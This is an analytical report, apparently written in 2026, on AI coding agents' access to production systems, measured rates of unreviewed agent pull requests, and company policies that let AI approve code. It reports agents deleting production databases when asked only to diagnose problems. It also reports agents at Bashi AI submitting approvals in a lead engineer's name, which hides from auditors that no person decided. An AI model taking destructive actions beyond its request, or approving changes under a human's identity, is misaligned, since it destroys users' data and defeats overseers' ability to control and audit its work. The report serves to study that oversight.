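In November 2026, AWS added guidance on its agent's expanded actions in GitHub, GitLab and other outside services, according to AWS's *Document history*. Some of these services store code and run deployments, so customers now have to check the agent's permissions there as well as in their AWS accounts.

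Hosting companies also build agents into their own products, and a promise that users will review changes may not always hold. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's agent prepares all destructive operations for the user to review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports that he or she asked that agent to analyse a connection error, and that it deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty one. The report does not mention a request for approval, but it is only one customer's account. The agent may have skipped the review, or the customer may have accepted the changes without understanding them.

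### Why incident collections give no failure rate

Organisations such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, collect reports of AI failures. These reports help show how agents cause damage, but they cannot show how often.

Collections of incidents do not show how often agents fail, because they do not count the agents that had access and did no harm. Suppose a collection lists ten deletions of production data in a year. That is one deletion per 100 agents if 1,000 agents had write access to production throughout the year, but one per 100,000 if a million did. Surveys of companies supply only part of the missing count.

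Trends are also hard to interpret without knowing how many agents have access. If the number of deletions doubles while the number of agents with access grows fourfold, the rate per agent has halved. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Claude models were involved in both the PocketOS deletion and the one in July 2026, but this could simply mean that many developers use Claude.

The count of failures is unreliable too. The public learned of the PocketOS and Replit deletions because the founders posted about them. A company that quietly restores its data may never report the deletion, so the count may be too low. Errors can also inflate it. A collection that relied on the first reports about the Swedish series would have included an AI failure that apparently never happened.

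The OECD's entries show how such errors persist. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes significant data loss but does not mention the recovery. The summary in OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) states as fact claims that Amazon denies. Both summaries are labelled as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's entry on *PocketOS* does record that Railway helped recover the data.

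Larger counts can be even harder to use. Chandler reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That definition covers far more than damage to production systems, and the figure is given without the number of agents in use.

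Deletions per 10,000 write operations would be a more informative rate than deletions per agent, because an agent that changes a database every hour has far more chances to cause harm than one that reads logs once a month. Comparing this with the same rate for people, who also delete production databases, would show whether agents do so more often.

Hosting companies are in the best position to count these operations, but they often cannot tell which ones come from agents. They can identify an agent that uses its own account, but when an agent uses a developer's login or a token it found in a file, its operations appear to come from the developer or script that the credential belongs to. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API handled the destructive command at PocketOS exactly as it would have handled one from a deployment script.

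## How often do agents' changes go unreviewed in public repositories?

Published estimates of the share of agents' pull requests in public repositories that get no human review range from about 12 to 84 per cent. Most of the spread comes from differences in how the studies define review, which projects they cover and when they collected their data. In projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people, those from people also often go unreviewed, by some counts at almost the same rate.

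### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Researchers recognise agents' work by the traces the tools leave, and Farrag (2026) lists the usual ones in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from their own bot accounts. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and usually Cursor work through the developer's account, so researchers look for branch names that begin with "codex/" or "claude/", or for a signature in the pull request's description. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) uses rules that cover more than 40 agents and also checks who wrote or co-wrote each commit. It classed 115,771 of 336,041 merged Java pull requests, or 34 per cent, as supported by an agent.

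In these studies, a "human" pull request is usually one with no detected trace of an agent. Developers can use an agent that leaves no trace, as engineers at Bashi AI did, so some changes in the human group were made by agents.

Much of the research on review uses the dataset described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It covers 932,791 pull requests by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. It also includes comments, reviews, commits and event histories for 33,596 of them, which come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity).

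Codex opened 65 per cent of the pull requests in this smaller set and Claude Code little more than 1 per cent, so an average over all five agents mostly describes Codex, and review differs greatly between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found review records for 5.4 per cent of Codex's pull requests and 51.2 per cent of Copilot's.

### The 61 per cent figure

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined who had commented on each of the agents' 33,596 pull requests. It found no review on 20,621 (61 per cent). Of the other 12,975, AI reviewers alone had commented on 7,625 (59 per cent), people alone on 1,316, and both on 4,034. A person had therefore visibly taken part in only 16 per cent of all the pull requests.

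To see whether this was specific to agents, Duma and colleagues turned to repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people. Adding the pull requests with no review to those with only AI reviewers gives the share without visible human involvement:

- Agents: (2,781 + 3,939) / 9,616 = 69.9 per cent
- People: (1,924 + 1,932) / 5,574 = 69.2 per cent

In the shared repositories, 29 per cent of agents' pull requests had no review of any kind, compared with 35 per cent of people's, so the overall figure of 61 per cent does not by itself show that developers neglect AI-written code in particular. That figure is high mostly because of the other repositories, where 74 per cent of the agents' 23,980 pull requests had no review and 90 per cent had no human involvement. The data do not show how often people's changes went unreviewed in those repositories.

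Those other projects are probably smaller on average. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the dataset, drew its sample of human-written changes from repositories with at least 500 stars. A project with one maintainer may have nobody else to review a change, whether an agent or the maintainer wrote it.

The totals are nearly equal, but the kind of review differs. Among reviewed pull requests in the shared repositories, 25 per cent of those by people had only human reviewers, compared with 8 per cent of those by agents. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 per cent of the comments on people's work. A person can give such an instruction with or without reading the code carefully.

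Duma and colleagues also removed 1,044 pull requests from the human group, about a sixth of the original sample, because bots or AI agents had written them. Any they missed would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Comments, approvals and merges

Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody approved it without commenting. Their total of 39,122 comments on agents' pull requests matches the number of discussion comments in the AIDev dataset. AIDev stores 28,875 formal review verdicts, such as approvals and requests for changes, in a separate table. Their count therefore seems to exclude those verdicts. If so, people approved some of the 20,621 pull requests counted as unreviewed.

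Duma and colleagues had to collect review and discussion records from GitHub themselves for some of the pull requests written by people. If they counted formal reviews for those pull requests but not for the agents' pull requests, their comparison understates how much review the agents' work received.

Their figures also include pull requests that projects rejected or left open, which did not change the shared code. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45 per cent of the agents' pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68 per cent of those that only people had reviewed. AI-only review is therefore likely to be less common among merged pull requests than among all pull requests.

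The overall share of pull requests without human comment would still be high if unmerged ones were excluded. By Kraishan's count, projects merged 24,014 of the 33,596 pull requests, and people commented on 5,350 of the 33,596. At least 18,664 of the merged pull requests, or 78 per cent, therefore had no human comment.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual check of 364 merged pull requests by agents, which similarly found that 79 per cent showed neither a round of feedback nor a commit by a reviewer. Only one of Codex's 167 pull requests showed either, compared with 29 of Copilot's 49. A pull request that a reviewer read and accepted as it stood would also show neither, so these figures measure only visible intervention and can't show how many changes went unread.

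### Is the person who started the agent a reviewer?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, from July 2026, includes a study that counts only merged pull requests. The researchers sampled 3,000 repositories that had at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and people. They collected the histories of the 2,860 they could retrieve, up to February 2026. On average across projects, 34.5 per cent of agents' merged pull requests had no human review, compared with 30.5 per cent of people's.

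These figures are averages of each project's own rate, so a project with ten changes counts as much as one with a thousand. If a large project skips review for 10 of its 1,000 changes and a small one skips it for all 10 of its changes, the average of the two rates is 50.5 per cent, although only 2 per cent of all the changes went unreviewed. The median rate of unreviewed changes in the study was near zero in every month for both groups, so the typical project reviewed almost everything. A minority of projects that often skipped review account for the average.

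The study also uses an unusual threshold for human review, counting a change as reviewed if any person, including the change's author, took part in the review thread.

| People in the review thread | Agents' merged pull requests | People's merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
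| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agents' changes get either more independent review than people's or much less, depending on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. If the agent is the author, the developer who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and 34.5 per cent of agents' changes lack one. If the agent is a tool, its user is the author, and 74.6 per cent of agents' changes lack an independent reviewer. An author cannot independently review their own work, so the figure for people's changes is 52 per cent (30.5 + 21.5) in both cases.

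A developer who gives an agent one line of instruction and then reads the result knows the code about as well as any reviewer would, so it seems fair to count them as a reviewer for catching coding errors. But the developer also chose the task and wants it finished, so they may share the agent's misunderstanding of what the change should do. Their reading doesn't provide the protection of having a second person consent to the change.

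The study also found that, across all merged pull requests, the share of agents' changes without human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 12 per cent in February 2026. The rate for people's changes stayed at about 14 per cent. Among repositories with agents' pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34 per cent in May 2025 to 13 per cent in February 2026. AIDev's smaller set ends in the summer of 2025, so studies that use it describe the period when developers reviewed agents' work least.

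The researchers interpret the fall as projects moving from merging agents' work unchecked to treating it much like people's work. A change in which projects and agents produced the most pull requests could also have contributed, since busy projects count for more in the pooled rate. The researchers contrast their result with work by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The two findings could both be true if more changes are reviewed but each review is briefer.

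### Who merged and who approved

Chung and Hassan sorted 29,585 pull requests from AIDev by who made the first commit and whose account performed the merge. A person's account performed 99.8 per cent of the merges, regardless of who started the work. For Cursor, Devin and Copilot, an agent started at least 96 per cent of the pull requests. For Codex and Claude Code, a person's account started at least 95 per cent, partly because those tools work through the developer's account.

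Almost all of these changes had human oversight, if clicking the merge button counts as oversight. But Duma and colleagues found human comments on only 16 per cent of pull requests in the same dataset. Most of the difference consists of changes that a person's account merged without any human comment.

Chung and Hassan also found that about 90 per cent of Copilot's pull requests entered a review phase, while 76.5 per cent of Codex's skipped it. A review request is enough to start this phase, so the 90 per cent may include changes that nobody reviewed. The projects' rules also matter. In 34 repositories that used agents of both types, the difference in review partly reversed, which suggests that some of the contrast between Copilot and Codex comes from the projects that adopt them.

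Formal approval is a stricter measure of review than a comment. In the five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* compared, someone other than the author approved 35 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 53 per cent of the people's. Projects merged nearly all the approved pull requests from both groups. They also merged 12 per cent of the agents' unapproved pull requests and 61 per cent of the people's. When a person's pull request was merged without approval, the author usually merged it.

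Of agents' pull requests, 65 per cent had no approval from another account, and projects merged 12 per cent of those, or 7.8 per cent of all agents' pull requests. Since projects merged 41 per cent of agents' pull requests overall, about 19 per cent of agents' merged changes (7.8/41) had no such approval. The same calculation for people gives about 36 per cent (28.7/80), nearly twice the agents' share.

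This result applies to agents that open pull requests from their own accounts. Nearly all the agents' pull requests in the five repositories came from Devin, which uses a bot account, so a person had to decide whether to merge them. Human authors with merge rights could merge their own pull requests, and a developer using Codex can do the same with the agent's work because the pull request is in the developer's name.

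In the crewAI repository, the AI review notice mentioned earlier, posted from a collaborator's account, appeared on 220 of the 283 pull requests by agents. On 162 of them, it was the only comment from another account. Without those 162 comments, the share of agents' pull requests with an outside review or comment across the five repositories falls from 89 to about 74 per cent.

### Figures from 2026

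More recent figures come from small samples. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), part of an index of agents' activity on GitHub, covers 230 merged pull requests by agents from 7 May to 5 June. In 44.3 per cent of them, no human reviewer other than the author took part. In Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), which covers 268 merged pull requests from 16 July to 14 August, the share was 54.5 per cent. Both samples come from repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars.

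If these were random samples, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 40. But the mix of agents changed. The later sample includes ZCode, which is missing from the earlier table and had a human reviewer on only 13.3 per cent of its pull requests. Amplifying does not say how many of the 268 pull requests came from ZCode. If 45 did, excluding them would lower the unreviewed share to 48 per cent, and chance could easily explain the remaining rise. Between the two samples, the share with a human reviewer rose for Copilot and Claude Code and fell for Cursor, Devin and Codex. This is too little evidence to establish a trend.

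Amplifying's definition also affects the comparison between agents. A developer who asks Copilot for a change can count as its reviewer because the author is Copilot's bot account, whereas a developer who uses Codex is normally the author and so cannot count. This may partly explain why 79.5 per cent of Copilot's merged changes in the later sample had a human reviewer, compared with 32 per cent of Codex's. It cannot be the only reason, because Devin also has a bot account and its rate was 32 per cent too.

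In Chung and Hassan's data, people's accounts performed nearly all the merges, even when the changes were unreviewed. A high merge rate with little review therefore doesn't establish that an agent merges its own work, although Amplifying interprets it that way.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed open-source repositories for AI research and development up to June 2026. Humans reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than others, but the gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, so a few very productive contributors seem to account for it. For a group the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 per cent.

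Human comments became rarer even on pull requests without traces of AI. By June 2026, the rate of comments had fallen to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI and to 46 per cent for those without. Pressure on reviewers could explain both declines, because regular contributors were submitting far more code. Some of the pull requests without traces may also contain AI-written work that the researchers could not detect.

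### Reconciling the figures

| Source | Changes counted | Counted as lacking review if there was | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all repositories | All pull requests, to mid-2025 | No comment from a person | 84% | Not measured |
| Duma and colleagues, shared repositories | All pull requests, to mid-2025 | No comment from a person | 70% | 69% |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, project average | Merged, to February 2026 | No person in the review thread | 34.5% | 30.5% |
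| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, project average | Merged, to February 2026 | Nobody except the author or the agent's user | 74.6% | 52% |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, pooled | Merged, February 2026 only | No person in the review thread | About 12% | About 14% |
| *Merged, Not Measured*, five repositories | Merged, opened January to June 2025 | No approval from another account | About 19% | About 36% |
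| Amplifying | Merged, May to June 2026 | No human reviewer except the author | 44% | Not measured |
| Amplifying | Merged, July to August 2026 | No human reviewer except the author | 55% | Not measured |

Comparisons within one study best show what affects the unreviewed rate, because the researchers' other choices stay the same. Limiting Duma and colleagues' count to the shared repositories lowers the agents' rate by 14 percentage points. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the rate rises by 40 points when the agent's user no longer counts as a reviewer. In the same study, the pooled rate fell by about 40 points between mid-2025 and February 2026.

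These effects also explain the conflict in the table between 12 per cent in February 2026 and 44 per cent three months later. Both figures can be right even if review did not collapse that spring. The method behind the lower figure counts participation by the pull request's own author as review and gives most weight to busy projects. Amplifying, the source of the 44 per cent figure, excludes the author, and its agent samples usually take one pull request per repository, so small projects count as much as large ones. Its method is closer to the one behind the 74.6 per cent average, which also excludes the author but includes the earlier months, when review was rarest.

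How agents compare with people also depends on the definition of review, though less on the sample. If any human participation counts, the review rates for agents' and people's changes are within a few percentage points of each other in both studies that measured this. If a second person must take part, agents' changes are reviewed less often than people's when developers merge them from their own accounts, and more often when they come from a bot account. None of these studies supports the claim that developers generally accept agents' changes unchecked while carefully checking each other's.

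### Reading without leaving a trace

A person may have read a change that has no recorded review. A developer can go through Codex's edits before opening the pull request, then merge it without comment. Colleagues can discuss a change in a call or a chat channel. Both *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and the study by Duma and colleagues warn that their data would miss such reading and discussion.

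Kraishan's figures on reverts fit this explanation. Projects later reverted 6.1 per cent of Codex's merged changes and 11.5 per cent of people's, although Codex's had by far the fewest review records. Such a low revert rate would be surprising if nobody had checked Codex's changes. But the rate may also be low because developers give Codex easier tasks, or because they rarely revert anything in the small projects where they use it.

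Published rates can also overstate how much review happens, since a recorded review may involve little reading. Chung and Hassan note that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look the same in their data. An agent can also act through a person's account, so an approval under a human name may not have come from a person. The published rates therefore measure recorded human activity, and the share of changes that a person read could be higher or lower.

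### Public and private projects

Public projects differ from companies' private code in ways that can make unreviewed changes either more or less common. Many have a single maintainer, who has no colleague to ask for a review. Others receive changes from strangers, which gives maintainers a reason to check them closely. A company usually has several developers who know the code, and may have customers or auditors who expect review, but it can also order its staff to produce more code than they can check.

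Review rates vary widely by type of project, even among public repositories. In Amplifying's July to August sample, 70.7 per cent of Cursor's merged changes had a human reviewer in repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, compared with 40 per cent across all the repositories sampled. For Devin, the figures were 32 and 13.3 per cent. The overall rates are lower because they include personal projects with fewer than ten stars, which are probably the least like a company's codebase.

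The popular projects in AIDev are also an unreliable substitute. Researchers included them because an agent had contributed and left a visible trace, so projects whose developers hide or disable such traces are missing. A company's own records avoid that problem if the company knows which tools its developers use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one large company, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent as AI came to write about nine in ten pull requests. In public projects, the pooled rate of human review had been rising.

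## How common are these grants inside companies?

Companies that publish a figure let an AI alone approve about 20% to 60% of their pull requests. Nobody has established how many companies allow this, and there is even less evidence on how many let agents deploy code or hold production credentials.

### Where smaller companies draw the line

At least five software companies besides Vercel and Intercom have published policies under which an AI's approval can replace a person's. Two of them rely mainly on fixed rules. One of these, Ona, sells tools for coding agents, including the AI reviewer it uses on its own code. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) reports that Ona's team of about 40 contributors has let this reviewer approve low-risk changes since March. A change qualifies if it has fewer than 1,000 lines and does not touch any of five areas: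 interface definitions, database migrations, infrastructure and test configuration, login and permission logic, and audit logs or monitoring. Engineers cannot classify their own changes.

The other company is Mirage. In May 2026, Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* appeared on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, under the title "We don't require human review on most PRs anymore". Mirage keeps a list of high-risk file paths, including those for infrastructure, database migrations and the identity service. A change that touches any of them needs approval from a person other than its author. For all other changes, Claude's approval is enough. Changes to the rules that define high risk also need a person's approval, so an agent cannot loosen them on its own. Mirage does not publish how many changes count as low risk, so the only evidence for "most" is the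 title on Hacker News.

Assembled, which makes customer-support software, leaves more to the AI's judgement. According to *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code review each change separately, and a third agent then applies the approval policy. The policy includes fixed rules, such as a limit of 1,000 lines, and rules that need interpretation, such as a ban on new architectural patterns. Whoever submits a change must show that it works, for example with a screenshot, and a person reviews changes to authentication, billing or permissions. Designers, product managers and other non-engineers submit 13 per cent of Assembled's pull requests. The AI can approve their small changes under a stricter policy, so some changes can be made without an engineer writing or approving them.

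Customer.io, whose software sends messages for other businesses, also lets the AI weigh the evidence. Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the AI first rates a change's complexity, then raises the rating if the change touches a sensitive area such as encryption. It then considers tests, rollback plans and other reasons for confidence. The AI can approve a fairly complex change if the evidence is strong, but people decide on infrastructure, architecture and changes that would break existing uses of the software.

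At Rewind, which backs up companies' data, more than a dozen specialised AI reviewers report their findings, and an ordinary program turns these into a verdict (North 2026, *Review is the bottleneck now*). Staff went through each repository covered and listed the paths that always need human review.

These policies differ on which changes count as safe. Mirage treats any change to its list of dependencies as high risk. A sizeable share of Rewind's pull requests are one-line updates to the company's own shared libraries, which North considers the most defensible changes to leave to the AI. Rewind's bot also reviews changes of up to about 10,000 lines, because North thinks size is a poor guide to risk. An automatically regenerated 3,000-line file could therefore pass with only the bot's approval at Rewind, while Ona would require a person's approval.

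### What people still do

At Ona, a person always clicks the merge button. That person seems to often be the author, since Stark attributes part of the gain in speed to engineers merging while the change is still fresh in their minds. Rewind requires a person to merge anything an agent wrote, but an engineer there can have GitHub merge their own change automatically once the bot has approved it.

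Each week, a person at Mirage reviews every change merged on the AI's approval. This is more thorough than Anthropic's sampling, but a fault may be live for days before the review.

Photoroom, a photo-editing app, no longer requires a review of every code change. Its *What are PR reviews good for anyway?* describes a policy under which people who own a part of the code can have an agent change it without a reviewer, unless it is a sensitive area such as billing, which needs human review. The owner must review changes that other people make. *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes how a team at the software consultancy Atomic Object also relaxed its rules. The team still requires human review for data models and interfaces, and it notifies everyone of every pull request.

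Other companies use AI in review but don't let it approve changes. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) reports that at Dropbox, agents rate the risk of changes and people decide what to do.

### The published shares

| Company | Date | Share without a person's approval | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | April 2026 | 58%, or 46% by its published counts | Pull requests in one large repository |
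| Intercom | April 2026 | 19% | The company's pull requests, probably those in its two main codebases |
| Customer.io | Undated | Over 60% | "All" pull requests, with no list of repositories |
| Rewind | June 2026 | About 40% | Pull requests the bot assessed in two weeks, including a week when its verdicts had no effect |
| Assembled | August 2026 | 43% | Merged pull requests, in the three weeks after the launch to the full team |
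| Meta | 2026 | 62% | Changes that its RADAR system reviewed, which exclude many of Meta's changes |
| A large company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | 2026 | 32% | Pull requests with no human review of any kind, whether or not an AI approved them |

The plain average of these figures is about 45 per cent, but it doesn't describe any real group of changes. Meta's figure leaves out changes that never entered its automated system, so it would be lower as a share of all Meta's changes. Rewind counts verdicts, while Assembled counts merges. These two measures would differ even within one company, because projects merge some kinds of pull request more often than others.

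The companies also differ greatly in volume. Customer.io's figures come from about 500 AI-approved changes over three months. If those were 60 per cent of its pull requests, it handled about 830 in total, or 64 a week. Ona merges over 1,000 a week. The plain average therefore gives Customer.io far too much weight, while a pooled figure would mostly reflect Meta.

The amount of code in a pull request can also change over time. At Assembled, engineers began to split large changes so that each part was more likely to qualify for automatic approval. If an engineer splits a 1,500-line change into three parts and the AI approves them all, the same code counts as three AI-approved changes instead of one that a person would have reviewed. Splitting can therefore raise the AI's share of approvals, but it does not explain the growth in Assembled's merges, because total lines of code rose even faster.

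Some of the difference reflects companies' choices. Assembled found its first policy too strict and loosened it, partly because engineers stopped asking for automatic reviews they expected to fail. Rewind's share is higher than Intercom's, which North attributes to more careful rules and to reviewers that know the company's code. The library updates are at least as likely to explain the gap. North expects Rewind's share to fall as the bot takes on more original code.

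Rewind's figure also comes from only one week of live operation. At about 40 merges a day, that is about 280 changes, of which the bot would have approved about 110. The real number is probably smaller, because the bot did not yet cover every repository.

Ona publishes no share, but its approval times allow a rough estimate. Before the change, 13 per cent of pull requests received an approval within ten minutes, and afterwards 73 per cent did. Suppose the agent approves a share *x*, always within ten minutes, and people approve the rest as quickly as before. Then

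*x* + 0.13(1 − *x*) = 0.73,

which gives *x* = 0.60/0.87, or 69 per cent. People may have become faster once they had fewer changes to review. If they now approve 30 per cent of their share within ten minutes, *x* falls to 61 per cent. Either way, Ona would be near the top of the table.

People do not necessarily review less than they used to when AI approves a large share of pull requests. Assembled merged 2.4 times as many pull requests as before it adopted agents. If the AI's 43 per cent share applies to the same weeks, people still approved 57 per cent of that larger number, which is about 1.4 times the old total (0.57 × 2.4 = 1.37).

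All of these companies except the unnamed one chose to publish. Customer.io and Rewind also say that no incident has come from a change their AI approved. A company that gradually started merging without review and never wrote a policy would probably not appear in the table.

### Surveys on review

Surveys can reach developers whose employers publish nothing, but the largest ones mostly measure who writes the code. In JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), over 15,000 professional developers reported that agents had fully generated, on average, about 47 per cent of their code in the previous month. JetBrains sells programming tools, though it weighted the answers to represent developers worldwide. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, puts the AI-written share at 52.7 per cent across more than 500 companies that use its platform.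 DX's recommended AI measures include this share, but none counts changes that merge on an AI's approval alone.

Questions about AI in code review are not much more helpful. In 2025, DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, asked how much people had relied on AI for code review (*Survey Questions*). A developer who reads an AI's comments and then approves the change could give the same answer as one who lets the AI approve it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) has 30,903 responses. According to Our World in Data, the survey's question on AI use asks whether respondents use AI tools or agents in their role at work. Our World in Data also warns that respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

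The academic survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* comes closer. It covered 203 users of coding agents, recruited in August and September 2026, mostly through LinkedIn and the paid-survey platform Prolific, and did not aim for a representative sample. Of these users, 52 per cent said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. The other 48 per cent cannot be counted as shipping code unreviewed, because they may have skimmed it or had colleagues who read it. Only 21 per cent said they relied on another developer when reviewing such code, and 12 per cent on another AI tool, but half required additional human review for high-risk changes.

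Sellers of code-checking tools, such as Sonar, have an interest in how such surveys turn out. In *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, Sonar introduces findings from over 1,100 developers by saying that faster code generation has not brought the large productivity gains many expected, and it points to verification as the new problem. Sonar's products address that problem, but its claim may well be right, and it agrees with what Assembled found in its own records.

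Among companies that allow AI approval and publish the result, the evidence suggests that AI approves roughly 19 to just over 60 per cent of pull requests in the code covered. It does not support an estimate for companies in general, which would also depend on how many allow AI approval. Suppose AI approves 40 per cent of changes at a typical company that allows it, and all companies make the same number of changes. The overall share is then 2 per cent if 5 per cent of companies allow AI approval, and 20 per cent if half do. The surveys are consistent with either figure.

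### Letting an agent run is not a standing permission

Platforms and survey companies have better data on how often people let agents work without approving each step. In late April 2026, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) drew on answers from 1,100 developers and other professionals. Stack Overflow asked whether they "currently allow AI agents to complete tasks without your intervention". The answers were:

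- never: 36 per cent
- rarely: 24 per cent
- sometimes: 19 per cent
- often: 15 per cent
- mostly: 6 per cent

Stack Overflow's article says that 60 per cent of respondents, the first two groups combined, block agents from making unapproved system changes. It also says that 63 per cent rarely or never let agents run on autopilot, and does not explain why the two figures differ. The question was about stepping in while an agent works, so neither figure shows what the agent's credentials allowed or who approved the finished change.

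Anthropic's records of how often Claude Code users skip manual approval have the same limitation. A developer can let an agent edit and test code all afternoon without approving any commands, and two colleagues may still have to review the result. That developer has given the agent freedom for one session, on a branch that affects nobody else. Another developer may approve every command, but work at a company where an AI then approves the pull request. That company has given a standing permission, which applies to every eligible change until somebody withdraws it.

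Developers also often treat reviewing an agent's code as separate from checking the actions it takes along the way. In the academic survey, 64 per cent of respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was almost the same, at 61 per cent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code.

Developers' personal habits are also a poor guide to company policy. In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, compared with only 2.1 per cent for differences between kinds of work. Published company policies, by contrast, mostly depend on the kind of change and apply to everyone on the team. Some of the variation between developers could come from their employers' rules, which the survey did not separate from personal preference.

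### Deployment rights

At many companies, permission to merge code is also permission to deploy it. Ona reports 329 deployments a week before its new policy and 1,037 after. Each figure is a quarter of the corresponding four-week total for merged pull requests, so Ona seems to count every merge as a deployment. The only thing preventing its agent from deploying is that a person still has to click the merge button. If Ona turned on automatic merging for AI-approved changes, it would remove the last human decision before release without changing any deployment setting.

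Asking companies whether agents may deploy would give misleading answers unless the question included merges that trigger a release. A manager could truthfully answer no because no agent is allowed to start a deployment job, even though code approved by an AI reaches customers within minutes. Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) asked 550 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and UK where deployments break down, which doesn't show who may start them. Temporal sells software for running automated processes, including AI agents.

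*Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that manual checks still control what reaches production, even though agents are now among developers' main tools for writing and testing code. Intercom is an exception, because its AI system already releases some changes itself, but one company isn't enough to estimate what percentage of companies allow this or what percentage of releases happen this way.

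### Production credentials

In the academic survey's one question relevant to production access, developers reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. One type was modifying test pipelines, deployment, infrastructure, databases or production configurations. For each of the seven types, between 21 and 36 per cent of respondents said they often approved it without close review.

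This shows that some developers have agents that ask to make such changes, and that some of these developers approve the requests with little scrutiny, but it does not give the share of agents with production write access. The category includes edits to a test pipeline as well as changes to a live database, and the percentages leave out people who said the action did not apply to them. After a developer approved a change to a configuration file, someone else may also have reviewed it before it took effect.

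Only 53 per cent of respondents restricted what their agents could access, and 20 per cent logged or audited what the agents did. The 47 per cent who did not restrict access cannot all have given agents production credentials, since only 38 per cent of the sample worked on projects involving production systems. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other respondents did.

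This evidence doesn't justify any percentage for production credentials, and a larger survey with the same method would still struggle to produce one, because respondents can only report access they know about. A developer at PocketOS would probably have said no if asked in early April 2026 whether the company's coding agent could delete the production database. A company could get a more reliable answer by listing the credentials that each agent's account, machine and build jobs can read, then using a copy of the system to test what each one allows.

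## Can an approval record show that a person decided?

An approval on GitHub shows which account approved a change, which version it approved and when, but not whether a person made the decision. Agents at the fintech startup Bashi AI worked through the technical lead's account. Manji found that 71 of 263 merges into the main branch had only approvals that an agent had submitted in the lead's name. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead.

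Studies of public repositories can use only GitHub's records. Manji could also search saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, which show the commands the agents issued.

### How Bashi AI approved changes

Bashi AI's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and had chosen to use approval by a second person as evidence that it controls changes. Its engineering team is Manji and two software engineers, and all three use agents.

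Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One session tracked the work and ran the merges. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests, drafted messages and submitted approvals through Manji's account. Others wrote code. The sessions also messaged each other.

During a long setup period, administrators could merge into the main branch without approval. A five-day transition began on 28 September 2026. From 3 October, a merge needed a passing run of one required test job and an approval from an account other than the author's, with no exemption for administrators. The study ends on 16 October, so it covers two weeks of enforcement.

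### Checking the rule from the records

Manji did not assume that GitHub had enforced the rule, and recomputed what the paper calls the "core gate property" for every merge. A merge has the property if it meets two conditions:

- Someone other than the author approved the exact version that was merged, and did so before the merge. Nobody had dismissed the approval, and the reviewer had not replaced it with a later review.
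- The required test passed on that same version, in a run that started and finished before the merge.

Suppose a developer at the web shop opens a pull request to fix the invoices, with these events:

| Time | Event | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer pushes the fix | A |
| 10:06 | The required test passes | A |
| 10:10 | A colleague approves | A |
| 10:15 | A script adds the latest changes from the main branch | B |
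| 10:16 | The required test starts again | B |
| 10:22 | The test passes | B |
| 10:25 | The colleague approves again | B |
| 10:26 | The script merges the pull request | B |

The procedure first identifies the last version before the merge, which is B. It then looks for approvals before 10:26 from any account except the developer's. The 10:25 approval names version B, so the first condition holds. Next it finds the most recent run of the required test on B that started before the merge. That run passed at 10:22, so the second condition holds too.

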